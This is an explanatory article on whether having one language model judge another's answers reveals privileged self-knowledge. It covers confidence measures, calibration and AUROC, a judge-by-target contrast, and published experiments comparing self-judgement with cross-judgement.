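# Does having one language model judge another's answers show whether models know themselves?

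## What it means for a model to know whether its answer is right

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as smoothly as right ones, so people who rely on them want an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. A common way to get that estimate is to show the answer to a language model and ask. The judge can be the model that wrote the answer or a different one. Researchers compare the two kinds of judge partly to get better estimates and partly to find out whether a model has knowledge of itself that other models lack.

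Suppose a small model gets the quiz question "Who was the third president of the United States?" and answers "James Monroe". That is wrong: the third president was Thomas Jefferson, and Monroe was the fifth. An experimenter then shows the question and the answer to the small model and asks whether the answer is correct. The small model puts a probability of 40% on "yes". A larger model, shown the same two lines, puts 3% on "yes". (The percentages are invented.)

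The small model is the target model, the one whose answer is judged, and both models act as judge models. When the small model judges its own answer, that is self-judgement, and when the larger one judges it, that is cross-judgement. Cross-judgement did better, but this doesn't show that the small model has no special knowledge of itself, because the larger model may simply know the list of presidents better. The small model's 40% is also low for an answer it had just produced. Its recall of the name may have been weak, which lowered its confidence. The question may resemble others that models tend to get wrong. Or the small model may hold some facts about Monroe that don't fit, in which case it judged the answer as any reader would.

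### Three claims under one name

Researchers use "self-knowledge" for at least three claims about a case like this, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The most modest meaning is that the model's confidence is accurate. For example, answers that the small model gives 40% are right about 40% of the time, or right answers tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones. Accurate confidence is useful whatever its source, and a model can get it from rules of thumb. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, point out that people may report low confidence on questions that look hard, whether or not they know the answer. This habit can make them look better at knowing their own minds, even though it involves no introspection.

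A stronger claim is that the accuracy comes from information about the model itself, rather than about presidents or quiz questions. For example, the small model's prompt might include the fact that it has answered only 30% of past questions on American history correctly. If the model has low confidence because of this figure, it is relying on a fact about itself, but the larger model or a person could use the figure just as well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gives a neater example using temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model can write a passage, look at how erratic it is and infer its own temperature, but an outsider can prompt the same model and make the same inference just as easily.

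A model has privileged self-knowledge if it has information about itself that an equally able outsider with the same evidence lacks. Comparing judges is interesting because of the claim that models have such knowledge. The outsider must be equally able, or a larger model's better grasp of history would count as proof that the small one lacks self-knowledge. The outsider must also have the same evidence, or a model would look privileged merely because nobody had shown the outsider that model's past results. In the Monroe case, the privileged information might be that the small model almost produced "Jefferson" instead of the name it gave, and its 40% would have to depend on that information.

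The idea of privileged self-knowledge comes from the philosophy of mind. *Varieties of Privileged Access* (Alston, 1971) defines privileged access as a person being in a favourable position, which nobody else shares, to know their own current mental states. Its forms include infallibility (one cannot be wrong about one's own states) and omniscience (one cannot be ignorant of them), but the general definition requires neither. So a model could often be wrong about itself and still have privileged self-knowledge, provided that a comparable outsider is wrong more often. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), Gilbert Ryle held in 1949 that knowing oneself differs from knowing others at most in degree, and only because we are always present to observe our own behaviour. An outsider who has read enough of a model's past answers has much the same advantage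 in knowing the model.

Privileged access works somewhat differently for models than for people. Alston wrote about mental states such as thoughts and feelings, whereas the correctness of "James Monroe" is a matter of American history. Privileged information can bear on it only indirectly, through facts about the model such as whether its recall succeeded. Anyone with the model's weights can also run a copy and read every intermediate number, so nothing inside the network is private in the way a headache is. The model's access can therefore be privileged only relative to what an outsider gets to see and how much computation the outsider may use. The definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* requires introspection to be more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge could run with the same amount of computation or less.

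Some researchers set a stricter standard for introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) defines privileged access as a report's dependence on internal states beyond what the input provides. It considers this necessary for introspection but not sufficient, because the model must also represent those states as states, not merely use them. The paper compares this with sentiment analysis, in which a model uses its internal states to label a film review "negative" but is not said to introspect. Comparing how accurately two judges predict correctness can at best establish privileged access.

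### Getting a judgement out of a model

The usual starting point is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic of models with up to 52 billion parameters. It claimed that large models can judge whether their own answers are true, with reasonably calibrated confidence once the prompt contains a few worked examples. It also claimed that models can learn to predict from a question alone whether they will answer it correctly, although this ability only partly carried over to new kinds of task.

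Their method for judging a finished answer is P(True). The prompt holds the question, the proposed answer and a choice between "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the experimenter reads the probability that the model assigns to each option as its next token. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, do the same with the words "yes" and "no". A model always leaves some probability for other words, so Park and colleagues divide by the total of the two:

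confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the small model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.45, its confidence is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, the figure in the Monroe case. The prompt need not identify the answer as the judge's own. Kadavath and colleagues note that a model in their setup could not distinguish tokens it had written from tokens supplied by someone else. Self-judgement and cross-judgement then follow the same procedure and differ only in which model is the judge.

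Unlike P(True), which is a judgement of an answer the model is shown, P(IK), short for "I know", is a prediction made from the question alone. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then added a separate output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the labels. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, their largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame placed before the question, the figure rose to 78%. P(IK) estimates how often the model will answer correctly, which is not quite the same as whether it knows the answer. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave them the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", which a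 model picking integers from that range at random would get right about 75% of the time.

An experimenter can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage and take the reply at face value. This works even when the experimenter can't access the model's underlying probabilities. However, according to *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), the stated percentage often doesn't match how often the model is right, so answers given with "90%" confidence may be correct much less than 90% of the time.

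A probe predicts whether a model's answer will be correct from the model's activations instead of its output. Activations are long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a question. Researchers record them for many questions, mark the model's answers, and fit a small classifier that turns activations into a probability of being correct. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a probability. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took activations from models of 7 to 70 billion parameters after the models had read the question but before they produced the first token of the answer. Their probes predicted correctness better than the confidence that the models stated in words.

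A probe's score can understate or overstate what a model knows about its own answers. A weak result may be due to the probe itself. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a small neural network scored 0.76 on the same task. The model was in its high-reasoning setting, where the linear probe did badly. A strong result may depend on information that has little to do with the particular model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, divide the content of activations into a public part, which any model that reads the question could compute, such as its topic, and a private part, such as whether the model's recall succeeded. A probe on a model's own activations may score well using only the public part.

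### Scoring the judge

Each of these methods produces a confidence between 0 and 1, and three measures assess the quality of a set of confidences. The table applies them to ten invented answers, six right and four wrong. One judge gives every answer a confidence of 0.60, while another gives varied but inflated confidences. The last column shows the inflated confidences after subtracting 0.65 from each and multiplying the result by three.

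| Answer | Mark | Flat judge | Inflated judge | Inflated judge, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 5 | right | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 7 | right | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
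| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Calibration error | | 0 | 0.305 | 0.115 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Accuracy measures how many verdicts match the marks, counting any confidence above 0.5 as a "yes". The flat judge and the inflated judge each give ten "yes" verdicts and are right six times.

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers by confidence, splits them into groups and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group. The inflated judge's top five answers have an average confidence of 0.91 and all are correct, a gap of 0.09. Its bottom five average 0.72 and only one is correct, a gap of 0.52. Its calibration error is the mean of the two gaps, 0.305. The flat judge's answers all fall into one group, with a confidence of 0.60 and 60% correct, so its calibration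 error is zero.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the confidences rank the answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often that bet wins. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of right and wrong answers. With the inflated judge's confidences, the bet wins on 23 pairs and loses only on the pair of answers 6 and 7, so the AUROC is 23/24, or about 0.96. The flat judge's confidences tie on every pair, and since a tie counts as half a win, its AUROC is 0.50.

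The flat judge is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. It needs only the target's overall success rate, which anyone could copy from a results table. The inflated judge discriminates almost perfectly, despite its poor calibration. An outsider with past answers and their marks can correct much of that calibration with a subtraction and a multiplication, which leave the AUROC unchanged. When comparing self-judgement with cross-judgement, a gap in AUROC therefore deserves more attention than a gap in calibration error, which may reflect only the scale each judge uses for its numbers.

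Real judges show the same split. Xiao and colleagues report P(True) judgements of answers by Gemma3-27B, a Google model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The verdicts were 78.9% accurate, with a calibration error of 0.197 and an AUROC of 0.707. Gemma3-27B gets 78.8% of MMLU right, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been about as accurate.

Park and colleagues found something similar when they put trivia questions to three commercial models, all since superseded, and separately asked each model whether it knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies matched its actual performance 90.7% of the time, the best of the three. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so always saying "yes" would have matched more often. Always saying "yes" would also have done better for GPT 5.2 and, by a wide margin, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose replies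 matched only 81.9% of the time. On a measure of discrimination where 0 is guessing and about 1 is moderate, Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest, at 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model with an AUROC around 0.7 may have to withhold many right answers to avoid most of its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the remaining ones are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, which the paper treats as typical of published results, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers to reach that target. The share of right answers withheld falls below 5% only once AUROC reaches about 0.95.

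A high AUROC does not show where the judge's information came from. Kadavath and colleagues' largest model reached 0.864 when it predicted its own success on trivia questions, but they noted that such a model might have learned how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer itself. They tried to separate these two possibilities by comparing two differently trained models. Xiao and colleagues see no obvious reason why a judge that is given a question and an answer should be better at telling whether the answer is right if it has the same parameters as the model that wrote it.

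## Separating knowledge of oneself from skill at judging

When a strong and a weak language model judge the same answers, the strong one usually finds mistakes that the weak one overlooks, including mistakes in the weak one's own answers. This can look like a discovery about self-knowledge. With S for the strong model and W for the weak one, the argument runs as follows:

1. S catches most of W's errors.
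2. W misses most of these errors when it judges its own answers.
3. A judge catches a model's errors by knowing something about that model.
4. So W lacks knowledge of itself, and S has the knowledge that W lacks.

A bolder version also credits S with self-knowledge, on the grounds that S scores well when it judges its own answers.

Premises 1 and 2 are observations, and both can be true. Premise 3 is false, and the argument depends on it even when nobody states it. In the Monroe case, S only needs to know the list of presidents to reject "James Monroe", and it would reject that answer just as firmly if a schoolchild had written it.

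W's failure is also weak evidence. W might have some information about itself, such as a faint sign that its recall of the name was weak, and still lose badly to S, because knowing the right answer is a much better guide. As for the bolder version, S gets most questions right, so it would score well on its own answers by accepting all of them.

### One hundred questions and no self-knowledge

In a hypothetical example, models S and W answer the same 100 questions. S gets 90 right and W gets 60. To judge an answer, each model works out its own answer to the question and accepts the one shown only if the two match. Each model always gives the same answer to the same question. The table shows the number of correct verdicts.

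| Questions | Number | S judges W | W judges W | S judges S | W judges S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Only S right | 35 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Only W right | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 92 | 60 | 90 | 62 |

S rejects 37 of W's 40 errors and W rejects none, but neither model has any self-knowledge. The rule doesn't use confidence, past results or anything about how a model arrived at its answer. W misses its errors because it repeats each mistake when it judges, and S catches them mostly because it knows the right answers. These results therefore don't show that S knows W better than W knows itself, as the argument above would conclude.

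S is equally unable to detect its own errors. It accepts all 10 of its wrong answers, whereas W, a much weaker model, rejects 7 of them. W answers five of those seven questions correctly. On the other two, W's own answer is also wrong but differs from S's, so W correctly rejects S's answer for a bad reason.

### The judge-by-target grid

The four totals form a grid, with a row for each judge and a column for each target:

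| | W's answers | S's answers |
|---|---|---|
| W as judge | 60 | 62 |
| S as judge | 92 | 90 |

No single comparison in this grid isolates self-knowledge. Reading down the column for W's answers, the gap between 60 and 92 mixes any advantage W has in judging itself with S's greater strength as a judge. Reading along a row keeps the judge the same, but one model's answers may be harder to judge than the other's. The self-advantage contrast uses all four cells:

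self-advantage = ½ × [(W on W − S on W) + (S on S − W on S)]

= ½ × [(60 − 92) + (90 − 62)] = ½ × (−32 + 28) = −2

The 32-point deficit that looked so damning for W almost vanishes once S's 28-point lead on its own answers enters the sum.

To see why the contrast works, suppose that each score is a sum of four parts: an overall average, the strength of the judge, the ease of judging the target's answers, and a bonus that applies only when judge and target are the same model. Then

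W on W − S on W = (W's strength − S's strength) + bonus

S on S − W on S = (S's strength − W's strength) + bonus

The ease of judging the target cancels within each line, because both scores in a line concern the same answers. The judges' strengths cancel when the lines are added, because they appear with opposite signs. This leaves twice the bonus, so the sum is halved. If the two models have different bonuses, the contrast gives their average.

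All this assumes that the parts add up, so that a better judge is better by the same number of points whichever target it judges, which is often doubtful. Suppose W judges by tossing a coin and is right 50% of the time on any target. S is right 95% of the time about W's answers, whose mistakes are crude, and 70% of the time about its own, whose mistakes are subtle. S would also score 70% on any other model with equally subtle mistakes, so its lower score isn't caused by judging itself. Yet the contrast is ½ × [(50 − 95) + (70 − 50)] = −12.5, an apparent self-disadvantage that arises only because S's lead over the coin is 45 points on W's answers and 20 on its own.

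Two models are not enough to detect this problem, because a true self-advantage and a lead that varies by target produce the same pattern in a two-by-two grid. Three or more models provide enough cross-judgements to check whether one judge's lead over another stays roughly constant across targets.

The contrast also depends on the choice of score. In the 100-question example, each model accepts all of its own answers, which earns S 90 points even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the same verdicts are scored by AUROC, both self-judgements get 0.50, S gets 0.92 on W's answers, and W gets 0.66 on S's. The contrast, which was −2 before, is then −0.29, a large self-disadvantage on this scale.

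### Repeated false beliefs and similar judges

The shortfall in both figures comes from repeated false beliefs, not from negative self-knowledge. If W answers "James Monroe" because it has the presidents in the wrong order, it will probably have them in the wrong order when it judges the answer too. An outsider without this false belief avoids that problem. The contrast therefore combines the benefit of any private information that helps a model judge itself with the harm from relying on the beliefs that misled it. A contrast of zero could mean that neither effect exists or that they cancel.

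A comparison of two question sets fits this account but can't confirm it. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small open models pick multiple-choice answers and then judge their own picks with a P(True) prompt. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, but only 0.667 on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so its wrong picks tended to get more confidence than its right ones. One would expect these results if the models firmly held the misconceptions.

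Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, because the two sets differ in many other ways. There was also no outside judge, so the errors on TruthfulQA may be harder for any model to spot. Each of the model's "own answers" was the option whose words had the highest average log-probability, not something the model wrote. Qwen2.5-7B got only 60% of ARC-Challenge right by this method. Some of its success at judging may have come from rejecting options it would never have chosen if asked directly.

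Similarity between models can move the contrast the other way. In the 100-question example, S and W give the same wrong answer on three of the five questions that both get wrong. If they gave the same wrong answer on all five, S would judge W correctly 90 times and W would judge S correctly 60 times, and the contrast would rise from −2 to 0. If they gave different wrong answers on all five, it would fall to −5. Self-judgement stays at 60 and 90 in every case, so the contrast changes only with how many mistakes the outsider shares with the target. Since models often do share mistakes, the choice of outsider can shift the result considerably.

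A judge may also accept answers more readily when they resemble its own, a habit related to self-preference. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, and each accepts all of its own answers and a random 80% of the other's. Self-judgement is then right 90% of the time and cross-judgement 74%, a contrast of +16 points. Yet neither judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC would be 0.50 for every pairing of judge and answerer. When a model's answers are mostly right, its leniency towards them can therefore be mistaken for self-knowledge.

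### What large grids have found

Researchers who fill such grids with real models usually want to know which judge to use, rather than whether models know themselves. They call the target a solver and the judge a verifier. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual questions. In the study's main grid, 21 post-trained models, which their developers trained further after they had learned to predict text, judge each other's answers and their own. The other 16 are base models without that extra training. The judge receives the question and an answer described as a student's, reasons in writing, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect".

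Lu and colleagues sort the pairs into self-judgement, judgement within a family (such as a large Llama 3 model judging a small one) and judgement across families. Their main measure is verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a target is right 60% of the time and the answers a judge accepts are right 75% of the time, the gain is 15 percentage points. This is roughly how much accuracy would improve if the target kept answering until the judge accepted. In a test on 144 pairs of small models, the gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three.

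Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged answers from other models in their family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that answered more questions correctly did not gain more from judging themselves. They accepted a larger share of their own and their family's wrong answers, and a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong answers.

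In the 100-question example, too, models gain more when another model judges their answers than when they judge their own. S and W accept the same 58 answers from each other, of which 55 are right, or about 95%. W therefore gains 35 points when S is the judge and S gains 5 when W is the judge, while each gains nothing from judging itself. A judge that merely solves the question again can never gain from self-judgement, so we should expect a low self-gain from models without any self-knowledge. A low self-gain is also compatible with a modest amount of self-knowledge that repeated false beliefs outweigh. It therefore doesn't show that models know themselves less well than they know other models.

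Differences in strength probably don't explain the overall ordering, since the same 21 models served as judges and as targets. They matter more for the claim that the strongest models gain least from judging their own answers. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from any judge, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60. A strong model therefore has much more room to show a gain when it judges weaker models' answers than when it judges its own.

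Lu and colleagues consider another possible explanation for why the strongest models gain little from judging their own answers, which is that they may have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which did gain something from judging themselves. If a model uses what it knows about its own reliability while answering, judging the answer afterwards adds little. Searching for phrases is a crude way to detect checking, and it doesn't show that the checks worked. Still, a model that judges itself poorly after a long piece of reasoning may have used its self-knowledge earlier, in the reasoning itself.

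Judges accepted more wrong answers from other models whose solutions were closer to their own. To measure closeness, the researchers converted solutions from twelve of the models into lists of numbers representing their content and wording. They found this relation across 24 pairs within families and 108 across families. The gain fell as similarity rose across families, but gains within families were too small to show a strong relation either way. These are correlations, and similar models may have other things in common, but the pattern suggests that much of the weakness of self-judgement is an extreme case of judging a similar model.

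Further training in reasoning widened the gap between self-judgement and cross-judgement. It raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy as solvers by 35.4% on average and improved their judgement of other model families' answers, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from judging themselves. Gains from judging were larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions. A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules without solving the puzzle, but checking an answer about who the third president was takes the same knowledge as giving one.

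### Frontier models judging their own proofs

The open models in that grid were fairly small. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of that year's leading models. The models wrote proofs for 80 recent mathematical olympiad problems, and the researchers kept 200 proofs with 1,860 steps. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the steps and found 780 incorrect, including any that relied on an earlier mistake. Each model then judged every step of its own proofs and the others'.

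Over all the proofs, the judges differed far more in how many errors they caught than in how many correct steps they accepted:

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.35% | 78.72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.15% | 78.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.50% | 43.72% |

Several comparisons in the results split by target look like evidence about self-knowledge only when the other judges' results are left out. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught a smaller share of errors in Gemini's proofs than in any other model's, so Gemini's errors were harder for both to find. Gemini's result alone would suggest that it has a blind spot for its own mistakes, and Pandit and colleagues relate that result to earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves.

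Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite result, finding errors in its own proofs more easily than in GPT-5's or Gemini's. This need not reflect self-knowledge, because the other two models also found Sonnet's errors the easiest to catch. Sonnet was the weakest of the three at writing proofs, with only 4 of its 72 proofs free of errors, and its mistakes were more obvious.

Gemini also accepted 92.86% of its own correct steps but only 85.09% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was also more likely to accept its own correct steps, though its acceptance rate varied less between targets. Target difficulty alone can't explain these gaps, because each judge did better on its own correct steps than on the other's. But the gaps concern only correct steps, where a lenient judge always does well. A judge that follows its own reasoning more easily, or accepts it more readily, would show the same gap even if it couldn't tell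 its correct steps from its incorrect ones.

The three models did better in one respect than the rule in the 100-question example, under which a model judges its own answers correctly exactly as often as it answers correctly. On all but a few problems in Pandit and colleagues' data, a model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had got right. So the models caught some of their own mistakes, but they may have done so by reading the proof afresh, which any outsider with the same text could also do.

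### Answering well is not the same as judging well

That rule also exaggerates how closely judging depends on knowing the answer. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the connection with 11 judges on 21 tasks, using answers from three weaker models. No model judged its own answers, so the study can't measure a self-advantage, but it shows how real judges behave on each group of questions in the example. The table compares the scores of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, on the multiple-choice test MMLU Pro with what the matching rule would score.

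| Judge's own answer | Target's answer | Llama 3.1 405B | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.96 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.60 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.74 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.31 | Share of errors that differ |

The real judge often accepted a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly itself. It also did well on right answers to questions it had got wrong. A tendency to mark answers correct explains much of both results. Averaged over the tasks, the share of answers that each of the 11 judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

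To separate this tendency from the effect of knowledge, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. For each question, they recorded whether the judge answered correctly and whether it judged correctly, then measured how strongly the two were correlated after controlling for whether the target's answer was right. Of the 33 correlations, one for each of 11 judges on three datasets, 25 were below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. The school mathematics results deserve less weight because the best judges answered almost every question correctly, leaving few failures to analyze. But the correlations were also mostly weak on MMLU Pro, where the judges gave many wrong answers.

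The link became much stronger when the researchers put the judge's own answer into its prompt as a reference. The correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. On MMLU Pro, the reference helped judges that got more than half the questions right and hurt the rest, which could now reject a right answer because it differed from their own wrong one. When a model judges its own answers, such a reference would presumably encourage it to accept its errors, since the answer and the reference would usually agree.

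These results make it harder to find an equally able outside judge. Two models with the same score on a test may differ a good deal in how well they judge answers to it, so matching them on test scores is not enough. The self-advantage contrast avoids this problem because it measures each judge's skill from its verdicts.

### Feelings of knowing in people

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people who can't recall an answer but feel that they would recognise it. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, had 168 students rank the general-knowledge questions they had failed by this feeling of knowing, and then tested their memory for the answers. Each student's own ranking had a mean correlation of 0.28 with later performance, which on this measure means that the item ranked higher did better in 64% of pairs.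 The correlation was 0.12 (56% of pairs) for rankings based on other people's average feelings, and 0.38 (69%) for rankings based on how many people could recall each answer. The students apparently had personal information that other people's feelings lacked, but item difficulty predicted their memory better than they did. In a follow-up with 106 people, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, added observers who had watched each person try to recall the answers. The observers predicted better than judges who knew almost nothing about the person, and the person predicted better still. Observers can therefore pick up some, but not all, of what looks like inner knowledge, through cues such as how long someone hesitates before giving up.

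## Experiments in which models predict their own and each other's correctness

In those memory studies, people predicted their own performance slightly better than observers did. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Xiao and colleagues looked for a similar advantage in language models. They had models judge their own answers and each other's, and concluded that models have "little to no privileged information about their own correctness".

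The target models answered questions from the academic test MMLU in free text. Their responses averaged 198 tokens (words or parts of words), though some mathematical ones exceeded 1,000. Another model, which had the correct answers, marked each response right or wrong. The judges were trained on nearly 10,000 of each target's marked responses and tested on about 3,500 others.

Xiao and colleagues made a judge by fine-tuning a model on one target model's record of right and wrong responses. The prompt is the yes-or-no version of P(True), with the target's name added. The model is trained to answer "yes" for right responses and "no" for wrong ones. The fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

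With two models this takes four judges, because each model trains once on its own marked answers and once on the other's. The outsider therefore learns from the same marked answers as the target. It may still be a better or worse judge in general, so the comparison needs the self-advantage contrast.

The most informative pair is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama3-70B. They have the same number of layers and the same layer width, so Xiao and colleagues expected fine-tuning to affect them similarly. The table gives the AUROC for each judge, both when it saw the answer and when it saw only the question.

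| Target | Judge | Answer shown | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.784 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.875 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.788 | 0.747 |

### Judging an answer that is there to read

With answers shown, Qwen judged its own answers better than Llama did, which on its own might pass for self-knowledge. But Qwen also judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, and by a wider margin. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the material, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%. The contrast removes Qwen's average lead:

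self-advantage = ½ × [(0.838 − 0.784) + (0.788 − 0.875)]

= ½ × (0.054 − 0.087) = −0.0165

So the two models were slightly worse at judging themselves, by about 0.017, than their general strength as judges would predict. For a smaller pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, the difference is −0.014. Models that repeat their false beliefs when judging their own answers would produce negative values like these.

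A group of three Gemma3 models from Google shows how much a weak model can gain from an outside judge. These figures are accuracies, with answers shown:

| Target | 4B as judge | 12B as judge | 27B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 68.7% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 77.2% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 79.4% | 81.2% | 82.5% |

The 4B model judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, and the 27B model judged the same answers with 83.1%. Someone deciding whether to trust the 4B model would do better to ask the 27B model. But the 27B model was also the best judge of the 12B model's answers and of its own, so being the best judge of the three is enough to explain its success with the 4B model's answers.

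The contrast of −5.7 percentage points for the 4B and 27B models probably doesn't reflect a serious self-disadvantage, because the larger model's lead depends heavily on whose answers are being judged. It leads by 14.4 points on the 4B model's answers, 5.7 on the 12B model's and 3.1 on its own. Always saying "yes" to the 27B model's answers would be right 78.8% of the time, close to the 4B model's 79.4% accuracy on them.

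### Judging before there is an answer

A strong judge loses most of its advantage when it can't see the answer it is judging. If it knows that the correct answer is Jefferson, it can reject "James Monroe" when shown that answer. If it sees only the question, it has to estimate how likely Llama is to answer correctly, and knowing about Llama helps with that more than knowing about presidents does.

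The AUROCs support this. Averaged over the two targets, Qwen's AUROC as a judge was 0.071 higher than Llama's with answers shown and 0.019 higher with answers withheld. Qwen may keep some of its lead because a model that knows more can better recognise a hard question. Withholding the answer also prevents a judge from agreeing with its own earlier mistake.

On these scores, the contrast turns positive:

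self-advantage = ½ × [(0.763 − 0.732) + (0.747 − 0.753)]

= ½ × (0.031 − 0.006) = +0.0125

This is about 0.013. Out of a thousand pairs, each with one question the target gets right and one it gets wrong, self-judgement would order about 13 more correctly than expected from the judges' general strength. Showing Qwen the answers raised its AUROC on Llama from 0.753 to 0.875, a gain nearly ten times as large.

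Xiao and colleagues illustrate their conclusion with accuracy rather than AUROC. After training, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%, which they treat as equal performance. These accuracies are weak evidence about self-knowledge, and the AUROCs are a better guide. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right, so always saying "yes" would have done as well as either judge. When Qwen was the target, the judges scored 83.1% and 82.8%, and always saying "yes" would have scored about 83.5%.

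The paper gives no confidence intervals for its comparisons of self-judgement with cross-judgement. Each AUROC here has a standard error of about 0.009 by a standard approximation. If the four errors were independent, the contrast would have a similar standard error and a 95% interval from about −0.005 to +0.03. The interval should be somewhat narrower, since all four judges were given the same questions and their errors are probably correlated. But this calculation leaves out differences between training runs, which can be just as large. Qwen2.5-7B judges itself in two of the grids with answers withheld, with AUROCs of 0.719 in one and 0.730 in the other.

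With answers withheld, the contrast is also positive for the smaller models, at +0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B and +0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. The three positive values weakly support a self-advantage, but two of them involve the same model and each is small enough to be noise. These results can fairly be read as showing "little" self-knowledge, at least of a kind that a trained judge can use on questions like these, but they don't establish "none".

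### An earlier test with better-matched models

Kadavath and colleagues had already found an advantage of almost exactly this size in 2022. Their two models, A and B, had the same architecture and 12 billion parameters each. A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, while B was trained on one pass through it and a larger body of lower-quality web text. Each model was close to an ideal outsider for judging the other, since the two were about equally capable and differed mainly in their training data.

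Both models learned to predict, from a trivia question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average confidence was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model was about 6 percentage points more confident, on average, on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other got right.

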